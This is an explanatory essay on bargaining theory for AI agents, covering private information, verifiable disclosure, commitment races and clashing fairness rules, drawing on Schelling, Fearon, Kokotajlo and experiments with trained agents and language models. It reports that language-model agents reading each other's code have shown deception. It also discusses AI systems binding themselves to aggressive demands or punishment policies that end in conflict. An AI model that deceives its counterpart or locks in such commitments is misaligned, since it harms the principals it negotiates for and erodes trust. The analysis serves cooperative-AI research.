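An agent has to infer the other side's limit from what the other side does, and its conclusion depends on how it thinks the other side behaves. If a seller's agent assumes that buyers bid their limits, it will conclude from a bid of 55 that the buyer's limit is 55, but in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium a buyer who bids 55 has a limit of 70.

A seller must interpret refusals with the same care. When the seller moving abroad asks for 45 and the buyer refuses, the buyer's value may be as high as 75, because buyers with values between 45 and 75 are waiting for the discount. A naive agent would infer a value below 45 and ask for 22.50 next. If buyers foresaw this, even one who valued the bicycle at 100 would refuse the first offer, since buying at once would bring a gain of 55, while waiting would bring 80% of 77.50, or 62.

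An agent therefore has to anticipate what the other side will learn from its moves. If a buyer's agent raises its bid quickly, the seller is likely to infer that the buyer is eager and make smaller concessions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* summarises a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations by Backus and colleagues (2020), which found that more patient buyers paid less.

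To detect a bluff, the agent has to consider which buyers would gain from behaving this way. Any buyer can claim to be unable to pay 45 without losing anything by saying so. Refusing to pay 45 and waiting for 37.50 is more informative. After allowing for the delay, a buyer who values the bicycle at 60 gains 18 by waiting and 15 by accepting. A buyer who values it at 80 gains only 34 by waiting and 35 by accepting. The refusal is therefore evidence of a lower value, because a keener buyer would have done better to accept. Ausubel and colleagues explain strikes and drawn-out lawsuits similarly, as costly ways to show that one's position really is strong.

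### When the agents start from different priors

In all these examples, both parties knew how likely each limit was. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that the standard theory depends on such common knowledge, which separately developed AI systems may lack. Torges calls this the prior selection problem. One system might make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff.

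Suppose a company's agent demands $50,000 to settle a patent claim and threatens to sue. A company with a strong case would sue, winning $40,000 after its costs and leaving the defendant $100,000 worse off, whereas a company with a weak case is bluffing and would not sue. The defendant's agent should pay only if it thinks the case is more likely than not to be strong.

The claimant's case is in fact strong. Its agent believes that 60% of such claims are strong and assumes that the defendant's agent believes the same. But the defendant's agent learned to negotiate among bluffers, and its prior is 10%. The claimant then hires an expensive law firm. Both agents know that companies with strong cases do this twice as often as companies with weak ones. Updating correctly on this evidence would raise a prior of 60% to 75%, but it raises the defendant's agent's prior of 10% to only 18%. The claimant's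 agent therefore expects the defendant to pay, but the defendant's agent refuses, and they go to court, although both companies would have been better off settling.

Neither agent reasoned badly. A smaller demand would not have helped, because with an estimate of 18% the defendant's agent would pay at most about 18,000, and the claimant can get 40,000 in court. More evidence would help, but it would take four signals of this strength to raise the defendant's agent's estimate above 50%. The dispute may end before then.

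According to Torges, a machine-learning system's priors could come from the random numbers that start its training or from the opponents it happened to meet. These differences may persist because the same behaviour often fits several models of the other agent. The agents could agree to adopt a common prior, but they would have to bargain over which one, since the claimant does better with a prior of 60% and the defendant with one of 10%. This argument is theoretical, and its importance depends on how far apart real agents' priors are. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects misjudgments to be especially likely between people and AI systems, partly because the two analyse information differently and AI capabilities are hard to measure.

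### Proof, and what it gives away

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implicitly assumes that the parties cannot prove their limits, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University. AI agents might be able to, for instance by showing the other side their instructions or code. Proof would settle the patent dispute, because a defendant's agent that knew the plaintiff's case was strong would pay.

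Sometimes being able to prove quality is enough to make sellers reveal it. If sellers can have their bicycles inspected, those with the best bicycles will do so. Buyers then assume that an uninspected bicycle is not among the best, so sellers of the next best have a reason to get theirs inspected, and so on down to the worst, a process economists call unraveling.

Proving a limit is different from proving quality, because the other side can use the limit to take the whole surplus. If the buyer proves exactly how much the bicycle is worth to them before the seller names a price, the seller will ask for that amount, leaving the buyer no gain. Staying silent may not help, because the seller may assume that a silent buyer is hiding a high value and ask for 100. In that equilibrium every sale goes through, but the buyer's expected gain falls from 12.50 to 0. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024)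 also concludes that, in a broad class of games, a party that can prove what it knows may end up worse off than if it could not.

A less precise proof can leave buyers better off. Suppose buyers who value the bicycle at less than 50 can prove only that much. The seller's best price for them is 25, and for everyone else it is still 50. Buyers who value the bicycle between 25 and 50 now buy it for less than it is worth to them, no buyer loses, and the seller's expected earnings rise from 25 to 31.25.

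An agent may be unable to reveal the private information that would help it reach a deal without also revealing information that could be used against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that has a strong army but cannot convince its rival of this. The country could avoid a war over territory by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The rival will not risk a surprise attack on a 50–50 guess, but would attack if it knew the right place. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens. Similarly, an AI agent that opens its code to prove one fact may also expose its principal's reservation value.

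The other side also has to worry about what it isn't being shown. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits to a public test but can also run private ones and reveal only some of their results. Even the public test becomes less persuasive if the receiver is unsure enough about how many private tests the sender can run and the sender could gain by being selective.

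DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. In the bicycle example, each agent would run a program that reveals its limit and trades at the midpoint if the other agent's program does the same, and otherwise reveals nothing and refuses to trade. Neither agent can take the information and then demand a better price. Because the disclosures are verified, neither can lie, so nobody has to pay them to be honest, and every worthwhile sale can go through. They prove that with such programs any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

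Each program's action depends on what the other will do, which is circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each program simulate the other, and at each step a program has a small probability of cooperating unconditionally, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by cheating.

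The harder problem is to show that the code an agent shows is the code that actually controls it. Reading the code must also not reveal the private information too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report only what both programs agree to disclose. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the necessary transparency. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that cryptographic tools for such commitments create their own security risks, and that language-model agents able to read each other's code have shown both deception and cooperation.

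Even with perfect verification, the programs can trade only if they are written to accept the same deal. If the seller's program will trade only at 60 and the buyer's only at 50, each classifies the other as cheating, and the bicycle isn't sold.

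## When does the power to commit help a negotiation, and when does it ruin one?

A seller's program that will accept only 60 for the bicycle cannot be bargained down. If the buyer's agent learns this before committing to a price of its own, it will pay 60, because the bicycle is worth 70 to its principal and the only alternative is no sale. The seller then gets 20 of the surplus of 30, instead of the 15 an even split would have brought. The sale fell through only because the buyer's program was also committed to a fixed price, 50.

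Each program amounts to a credible commitment, so the power to commit can win a better price or lose the sale. Lacking that power can also do damage, because some deals depend on a promise that nobody can trust without it.

### The advantage of having no way back

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained why rigidity can help a negotiator. When a buyer and seller know each other's limits, at any price between those limits at least one of them would give ground rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Logic alone therefore doesn't settle the price. The advantage goes to a party that has made it impossible, or against its own interest, to give way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting this idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it at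 work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 is useless if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then bring the total cost above $21,000, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

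The bet works only under certain conditions:

- The seller must see it. A secret bet binds the buyer without changing what the seller asks for.
- The buyer must have no way out. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller could offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the bargaining would start again.
- The buyer must bet first. If the seller has already made an equally binding commitment to $19,000, the bet simply kills the sale.

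Negotiators often commit to a position by staking their reputations on it. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that the company can afford $2.00 an hour, so that the officials would lose their jobs if they came back with $1.60. Management can see that the officials can't back down. Other negotiators commit by arriving with instructions that nobody can change before the talks end.

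Committing to a position does not require superior intelligence. A sophisticated negotiator may even find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. Bargaining competence therefore includes knowing when to give up options, which is an unusual skill for an agent built to keep finding better ones.

### A game over ten units

Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 8 or to stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the units evenly, and a flexible agent yields to a committed one. The first agent's gain comes first in each cell.

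| | Second agent stays flexible | Second agent commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| First agent commits to 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

The even split is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could get 8 instead of 5 by committing. There are two equilibria in which exactly one agent commits. In each, the agents divide the full amount, but the flexible one could reasonably object to getting only 2.

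If neither agent has a reason to take a particular role, the remaining equilibrium is for both to choose at random. If the other agent commits with probability *q*, committing brings 8(1 − *q*) on average and staying flexible brings 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.6, so each agent commits 60% of the time. In 36% of negotiations, both commit and get nothing. Each agent gets 3.2 on average, less than the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

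Smaller demands do less harm. By the same calculation, if the agents can commit to demanding 6, each does so with probability 0.2, they fail to agree 4% of the time, and each gains 4.8 on average. If they can commit to demanding 9, they fail 64% of the time and each gains 1.8 on average.

The agents do badly because each commits without knowing about the other's commitment. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins and the other accepts what is left. When they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer once it is signed but reaches the other side only later, so two letters can cross and leave both writers bound to incompatible prices. Both would then like to undo their commitments, but they disagree about which of them should withdraw.

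### Commitments that may not hold

A leader who vows never to give way may later find that the penalty for backing down is very small. Vincent Crawford's 1982 theory of disagreement starts from this uncertainty. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a version in which both parties announce demands at once. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns its penalty for backing down. With probability *q* the penalty exceeds the value of the whole prize, and otherwise it is zero. Each party then stands firm or accepts what the other has offered. For every *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the parties have probability *q*² of ending with nothing. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of this outcome.

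Suppose, in a variant of the ten-unit game, that an attempt to commit to 8 works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent flexible. Trying raises an agent's expected gain from 5 to 6.5 if the other agent doesn't try, and from 3.5 to 3.75 if it does. Both agents therefore try, whatever they expect of each other. A quarter of the time both commit and they reach no deal, so each gets 3.75 on average instead of the 5 it would get if neither tried.

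More reliable commitments make the agents fail to agree more often, up to a point. If attempts to commit work 60% of the time, the agents fail to agree 36% of the time. Above 60% reliability, in the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, the failure rate stays at 36% because they try to commit less often.

Dutta's own contribution is more encouraging. In public disputes, both sides often learn how much each would lose by backing down before either has to decide whether to do so. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill in 2011, nobody knew whom the public would support. Huge rallies then showed that Hazare would lose more by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way.

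In this setting, an extreme demand can backfire by strengthening the opponent's commitment. Suppose backing down costs a party 3 units. If the other side offers 2, the party would lose by accepting, so it stands firm even if that means no deal. If the other side offers 4, it gains 1 by accepting. Dutta shows that disagreement disappears if both sides face the same cost of backing down, both observe it almost exactly, and it can take any value from zero to more than the prize. The result is sensitive to these details. If the costs can only be zero or prohibitive, disagreement remains possible even when everyone can see them.

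### When nobody can make a binding promise

A commitment can also be a promise, and parties who cannot make promises lose deals that both want. Schelling points out that companies value the "right" to be sued because nobody would lend them money without it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the same idea to explain how two countries could fight even if their leaders reason well and agree about everything relevant.

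Suppose A and B dispute a territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, this range runs from *p* − *c*ₐ to *p* + *c*ᵦ, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ are the two sides' costs of fighting. The width of the range is the two sides' combined cost, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

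The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, since countries can pay each other or link one issue to another. That leaves two main explanations for war between rational opponents. One is that a side has private information and a reason to misstate it, as in the patent dispute. The other is that a side cannot commit to keeping the agreement.

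Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall permanently from 0.6 to 0.4. The territory yields benefits every year, and this year's benefit is a tenth of its total value. After subtracting 0.1 for the losses from fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A now but will be worth only 0.3 next year. B, which makes the demands in Fearon's model, will then leave A no more than 0.3. The most B can offer for peace now is this year's entire benefit. That would give A 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is less than 0.5, so A attacks.

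Both sides would have been better off with a permanent split that gave A 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. B would gladly promise this today, but both can foresee that in a year B could demand 0.7 for itself and A would have to accept.

Fearon's general condition for such a war is

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining side's cost of war in units of one year's full benefit, and *δ* is the weight of next year relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 and the right side is 0.01. A smaller shift can pass peacefully. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.55, waiting would be worth 0.505, slightly more than war. A would still choose war if B could not fully dictate terms and the later agreement fell halfway between the two sides' limits, because waiting would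 then give A 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from war.

A and B have no secrets, so more openness would not help them. A fights to escape the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Fearon finds this motive in Germany's fear of growing Russian power in 1914, when no Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been believable. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. A rising side can sometimes prevent the problem by giving up part of what is making it stronger.

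### What changes for AI agents

Schelling observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of their methods are ambiguous or only occasionally available, which limits both the promises they can make and the trouble they can cause. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could differ in this respect. Such a system could make a drastic, permanent commitment by altering its own code, and others might find it far easier to believe than a human vow.

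Today's agents are far from being able to make strong commitments. For example, an instruction never to sell below 60 is a weak commitment if the other side can't see it, the model might not follow it, and the principal can rewrite it.

Even an agent that could prove which code controls it would have to show that nothing outside the code, including its principal, can undo the commitment. Software is easy to copy, so the principal might keep a flexible version of the agent and swap it in when the talks stall. A seller who suspects this will wait. As in the house bet, the bargaining then moves to whoever can lift the commitment.

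Running many copies of an agent can also make its firmness more believable. According to Schelling, a union that negotiates with many employers can say convincingly that a concession to one would become a concession to all. A company whose agent runs as thousands of copies under one published pricing rule can make a similar argument. The argument is credible only if outsiders can see the deals, since a secret discount sets no precedent.

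Quick, reliable communication lets an agent see the other's commitment before making its own, which prevents the crossed letters. But if agents can bind themselves faster than they can learn what others have done, they are back in the game with the 36% failure rate. Speed is also dangerous when attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. With the same costs as before, A needs at least 0.65 to stay peaceful and B will concede at most 0.55, so no settlement is stable. Fearon considers such an extreme advantage rare among states and thinks smaller ones mostly narrow the range of possible deals. We don't know whether AI agents would face larger first-strike advantages than states do.

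AI agents can easily build trust in small steps because they act quickly. Schelling imagines two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does. Each might cheat once the other has paid, but if they alternate small contributions, neither risks much at any point. Two agents could divide a data purchase into a thousand exchanges with almost no extra time or effort.

Whether a greater ability to commit makes AI agents safer therefore depends largely on what they commit to. If B could bind itself to leave A with 0.6 of the territory, the war would not happen, and neither side would have a reason to regret B's new power. But the same ability could cause a war if both sides used it to bind themselves to demanding 0.8. Conditional commitments and enforceable contracts can favour promises over demands, but only if both sides adopt them in time.

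### The race to commit

An agent in the ten-unit game gets 8 if it commits first and 2 if the other agent does. Kokotajlo worries that this gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so give in to any threat they believe, unless the effect on their reputation outweighs what they would lose by refusing.

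"Before" refers here to what an agent has learned, and only loosely to clock time. Once an agent knows that the other will insist on 8, its best reply is to accept 2. Modelling the other side is normally a large part of bargaining competence, but here it becomes a liability. The agents would make wiser commitments if they all waited, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. They may therefore be permanently bound by decisions they made when they understood very little about bargaining.

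Kokotajlo argues that even a system that becomes highly intelligent may see the danger too late, because the pressure applies while it is still immature. People seldom ruin each other this way, but they find it hard to bind themselves and they live among many others who remember how they behave. Neither need be true of a powerful AI system. Kokotajlo presents the argument tentatively and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

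Perhaps an agent can escape a rival's threat by refusing to look at what the rival has committed to. Schelling noted that a threat has no effect on someone it cannot reach. A rival who knows that the agent is not looking therefore gains nothing by committing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally relied on a similar idea, that each side should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, but still hopes that the proposal can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Refusing to look is risky in any case, because an agent that acts on its prior alone may collide with another that does the same.

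A more promising answer is to make aggressive commitments unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing 10. The first considers 5 fair, but the second has committed to demanding 8. If the first accepts only 60% of the time, and both get nothing when it refuses, the second expects 4.8, less than the 5 it would get from an even split. The first expects only 1.2, instead of the 2 it would get by always accepting. But a rival that foresees this policy has no reason to demand 8.

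Not all agents have to behave this way. If some always reject a demand for 8 but accept an even split, committing to 8 yields more on average than proposing an even split only when more than 62.5% of the agents one might meet give in. AI systems that learn from human behaviour may well pick up some of this stubbornness, in which case the purely calculating agents in Kokotajlo's argument could be rare.

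These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Turning down 2 units when the alternative is nothing is itself a commitment, and it deters only rivals who learn of it before making their own commitments. A rival could also commit to demanding 8 no matter how often others refuse, hoping the others will adapt. The policy also needs a standard of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who tries to bully them, but define a reasonable demand slightly differently. When they meet years later, each makes a request it considers fair, and they end up at war.

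## What happens when two fair-minded agents disagree about what is fair?

Kokotajlo's two AI systems ended up at war because each had a slightly different idea of a reasonable demand. Such differences can arise easily, because there are several precise definitions of a fair agreement and a good argument for each. Game theorists call these definitions bargaining solutions. Each is a rule for picking one agreement, based on the disagreement point and what every possible agreement is worth to each party.

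### Four rules for ten units

The choice of rule hardly matters for the bicycle. With limits of 40 and 70, three of the four best-known rules set the price at 55, and the fourth allows any price in that range, because the gains always total 30. The rules give different results when the parties cannot transfer gains to each other one for one, as they can with money.

Suppose A and B have ten units of computing time to divide and cannot pay each other. Each unit is worth 1 to A, but A can use only six. Each is worth ½ to B, who can use all ten. If they don't agree, both get zero. If A takes *x* units, up to six, and B takes the rest, A gains *x* and B gains (10 − *x*)/2.

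- The utilitarian solution makes the total gain as large as possible. A unit is worth twice as much to A, so A gets all six that it can use.
- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, *x*(10 − *x*)/2, which is largest when *x* is 5.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope for. A could gain at most 6 and B at most 5, so *x*/6 = (10 − *x*)/10, and A gets 3.75 units.
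- The egalitarian solution gives both the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Then *x* = (10 − *x*)/2, and A gets 3.33 units.

| Rule | Units for A | Units for B | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.13 | 6.88 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

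All four splits are Pareto-optimal, so the case for each rule rests on other principles.

Nash proved in 1950 that only the product rule meets four conditions, if the parties can also agree on lotteries. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, and parties in identical positions must gain equally. The scale used to measure a party's gains must not affect the outcome. If B's units counted as 1 each instead of ½, A would still get five. Finally, removing options the rule did not pick must not change its choice, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If A could use all ten units, the rule would give it five, so a limit of six makes no difference.

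Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the fourth condition. Under their rule A's limit matters, because without it A could hope for 10 and would get five units instead of 3.75. They replaced the condition with monotonicity, which says that if one party's options improve while the other's best possible gain stays the same, the party whose options improved should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the best compromise is worth 6 to each of two parties, and neither could ever get more than 8. Then a new option appears, worth 8 to the first and 5.6 to the second. The product of their gains rises from 36 to 44.8, so the Nash solution moves to the new option and the second party loses 0.4, although its options have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would use a lottery worth about 6.15 to each.

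The rationale for the egalitarian solution is that neither party could have produced the surplus alone, so both should benefit equally. The rationale for the utilitarian solution is impartial concern for everyone, which means giving each unit to whoever benefits most from it. Both solutions require a common scale for comparing A's gains with B's. If B's units counted as 1 each, the egalitarian solution would give A five units instead of 3.33, and under the utilitarian solution every division of the first six would be equally good. The utilitarian solution also does not depend on the disagreement point. If A could use all ten units, A would get all ten and B would gain nothing from the deal.

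Theorists have proposed many more rules. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives one that rescales each party's payoffs before adding them, so it needs no common scale. Here it gives A six units. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes another that leaves both parties equally far below their best possible result, which here gives A four. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, present three of the rules as cases of one formula, in which a number α expresses how much one dislikes inequality. The formula gives the utilitarian solution when α = 0 and the Nash solution when α = 1, and it approaches the egalitarian solution as α grows. With α = 2, A gets 4.14 units.

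### Claims that add up to 12.67

Suppose A insists on the utilitarian split and B on the egalitarian one. A claims 6 units and B claims 6.67, for a total of 12.67 when only ten are available. They make no deal and both get nothing, although each would have gained at least 2 under any rule in the table.

This can happen even if neither agent is selfish. If they swapped positions, A would still want the units to go where they do the most good, and would settle for four. Neither is mistaken about the facts, since both know what the units are worth, how many A can use and what happens if they fail to agree.

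Disagreement about fairness blocks a deal only when the two claims add up to more than the 10 units available. If A were the egalitarian and B the utilitarian, they would claim only 3.33 and 4 units, leaving 2.67 unclaimed. As it is, each favours the rule that suits its own side. That looks suspicious, but an outsider who sees the conflicting claims can't easily tell whether each agent believes its rule is fair or just finds it convenient. Even a small difference between the rules can block a deal, as when A uses α = 1 and B uses α = 2 and they claim 5 and 5.86 units.

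B would do better to accept four units than to get nothing, but a policy of refusing unfair offers can deter others from making them. According to Torges, an agent could acquire such a policy by competing with other agents in training, or its developers could build it in. The agents could try to agree on a rule first, but they would have to bargain over which one, just as they would over a common prior.

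### Bach or Stravinsky

In the smallest game with this difficulty, two friends want to go to a concert together but have to choose separately which one to attend. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, though each would rather hear the other's favourite together than their own alone.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare two versions. In the symmetric one, a friend gets 3 at their preferred concert and 2 at the other, provided they go together, and 0 alone. If both can see the same coin toss, they can let it decide, and each gets 2.5 on average. Every impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, recommends this. The asymmetric version has no such obvious answer:

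| | Second friend at Bach | Second friend at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First friend at Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First friend at Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. Going to Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The Nash solution selects the coin toss because these payoffs have the highest product, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects it because each player gets the same share, 75%, of the best they could get. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases in which separately trained agents follow fairness rules that conflict in this way.

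Impartial rules do exclude some demands. If the friends could have 15 and 10 at one concert or 1 and 11 at the other, the second friend might want the 11. But that outcome has a lower total and a bigger gap, and it leaves the worse-off friend with less, so no impartial rule would choose it.

If one friend visibly commits first, the other will follow. But Torges points out that if they face the same choice every week, each may be willing to sit alone for a while in the hope that the other will give in for the rest of the season.

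The same structure exists in much richer games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models, includes a proof that two players who border the same neutral province can have two efficient equilibria, each better for a different player.

### The experiments of 2021

Stastny and colleagues trained agents, small programs that learned by trial and error, in four games and then paired agents that had never played each other. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour lowers that player's score.

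The other two games, which have several ways to cooperate, are the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly, and a new version of the Coin Game with shared coins. The players can collect shared coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefit one player more. Each player can also collect certain coins of its own colour by itself. Taking only shared coins gives the highest total, but a more equal result requires the favoured player to let the other take some coins alone.

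The agents learned by one of two methods. In the first, a variant of tit-for-tat, an agent learns how to play if both sides follow a given fairness rule and how to punish a partner that breaks it. Some of these agents were given the utilitarian rule, and others a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality. In the second method, called LOLA, an agent has no explicit fairness rule but considers how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

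In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the other two, separately trained agents that followed the same fairness rule did slightly worse than partners trained together, and those that followed different rules did much worse. On a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules, two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 in the new Coin Game, while a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12.

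When the two rules were swapped between the players, however, the score was 0.92. This is probably because a disadvantaged player that cares only about the total claims nothing extra, so its partner has nothing to object to. The same behavior left 2.67 units to spare in the earlier example. In the bad pairing, agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

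Even without being given a fairness rule, the LOLA agents had trouble coordinating in the concert game. Different pairs settled on different efficient outcomes during training, and when the researchers mixed the pairs, the new partners often failed to meet.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable rules instead of one. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following another rule on the list, and if so it may switch to that rule. It punishes only behaviour that no listed rule explains. Two agents with both rules on their lists scored 0.91. But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's rule, so it can be exploited.

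An agent gains nothing by holding out against another agent that also holds out. The paper proves that if two agents follow different rules, and each rule would be stable if both followed it, then each agent gets at most what the rule less favourable to it would have given. In the ten-unit example, A gets 0 by insisting on the utilitarian split but would have got 3.33 by accepting the egalitarian one.

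These experiments show that fairness rules can clash, but they don't show how often agents would acquire clashing rules. The researchers chose the rules for the tit-for-tat agents and, in the concert game, discarded runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome instead. They also let each agent know the other's payoffs.

Some rules reward lying when agents' valuations are private. If B claimed that its units were worth ¼ each, the egalitarian solution would give it eight units instead of 6.67. If B claimed they were worth 2 each, the utilitarian solution would give it all ten. The Nash solution would give B five units in either case, which is a practical argument for it.

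### What language models do

Language models vary widely in how well they handle the concert game, often called by its older name, Battle of the Sexes. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the last round, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Letting models exchange messages did not reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o coordinated better without messages than with them, and results differed between English, Arabic and Vietnamese. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Akata and colleagues improved coordination by prompting the model to think about the other player first. These are mostly older models, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best agents.

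*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), in which models bargained over prices, is a closer parallel to pairing separately trained agents. Except for GPT-4o-mini, models closed more deals with models from their own family than with models from another family. Different ideas of fairness could explain this, but so could differences in how the models word offers or interpret replies.

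Other studies asked models directly what they consider fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models rank several standards in the same order as people do. Both put envy-freeness first (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and proportionality second (each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total by their own valuation). But most models were more likely than people to judge envy-free divisions fair, and less likely to judge divisions fair if they met only weaker standards. An agent could therefore share its principal's ranking of fairness standards and still reject an offer that the principal would consider fair. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models, unlike the human respondents, mostly chose efficient divisions even when these were very unequal.

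Moore and colleagues compared the Nash and utilitarian rules by asking American adults to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. When the rules pointed to different proposals and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the Nash rule and 17% the utilitarian one. When participants also saw charts, between 67% and 76% matched the Nash rule. GPT-4's answers favored the Nash rule even more strongly. But in one set of scenarios where both rules pointed to the same proposal, GPT-4 mostly chose it no more often than chance, so it was evidently not just applying the Nash rule.

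### Would similar training produce similar norms?

People who grow up in different societies bargain differently, and Torges uses this as an analogy for separately developed AI systems. The evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject small ones.

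Torges cites Henrich and colleagues (2005), who found that average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the sum, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone from a society where 45% is normal could easily reject an offer from a proposer who is used to offering 25%.

The analogy has several weak points. A player may make a low offer because they expect the other player to accept it, not because they think it is fair. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) found systematic cultural differences in how people respond to offers but not in the offers they make. Most importantly, the two sides in these studies usually came from the same society, so the results do not show what happens when people with different norms bargain with each other. A 2011 review by Matsumoto and Hwang found less cooperation between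 cultures than within them in most studies, though a few found no difference. Torges considers this weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers.

AI agents may differ less than people do, since developers train language models on much of the same text. Simple games provide some support for this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes games in which two players each demand part of a fixed sum and get nothing if the demands exceed it. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from about 32% to 51%. Almost any two of these averages add up to no more than 100%, so the more common problem would be money that nobody claims.

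An even split is the obvious answer when the players' positions are identical, and every impartial rule produces it. When positions differ, a shared norm of splitting evenly does not help agents and may mislead them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that had to share resources for projects with different needs. The agents asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds another division would have been better for them jointly. In such cases, the agents agree about what is fair before they have learned enough about what each side needs.

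Moore and colleagues also checked how often the Nash and utilitarian rules lead to different choices in existing data sets about moral and social judgments. The rate was 0.7% in one, 1% in another and 15% in a third. These figures suggest that agents with different rules would often agree when choosing between a few fixed options, as in those data sets, because two rules can easily pick the same one. But when agents divide something into shares of any size, even a slight difference between rules produces different claims.

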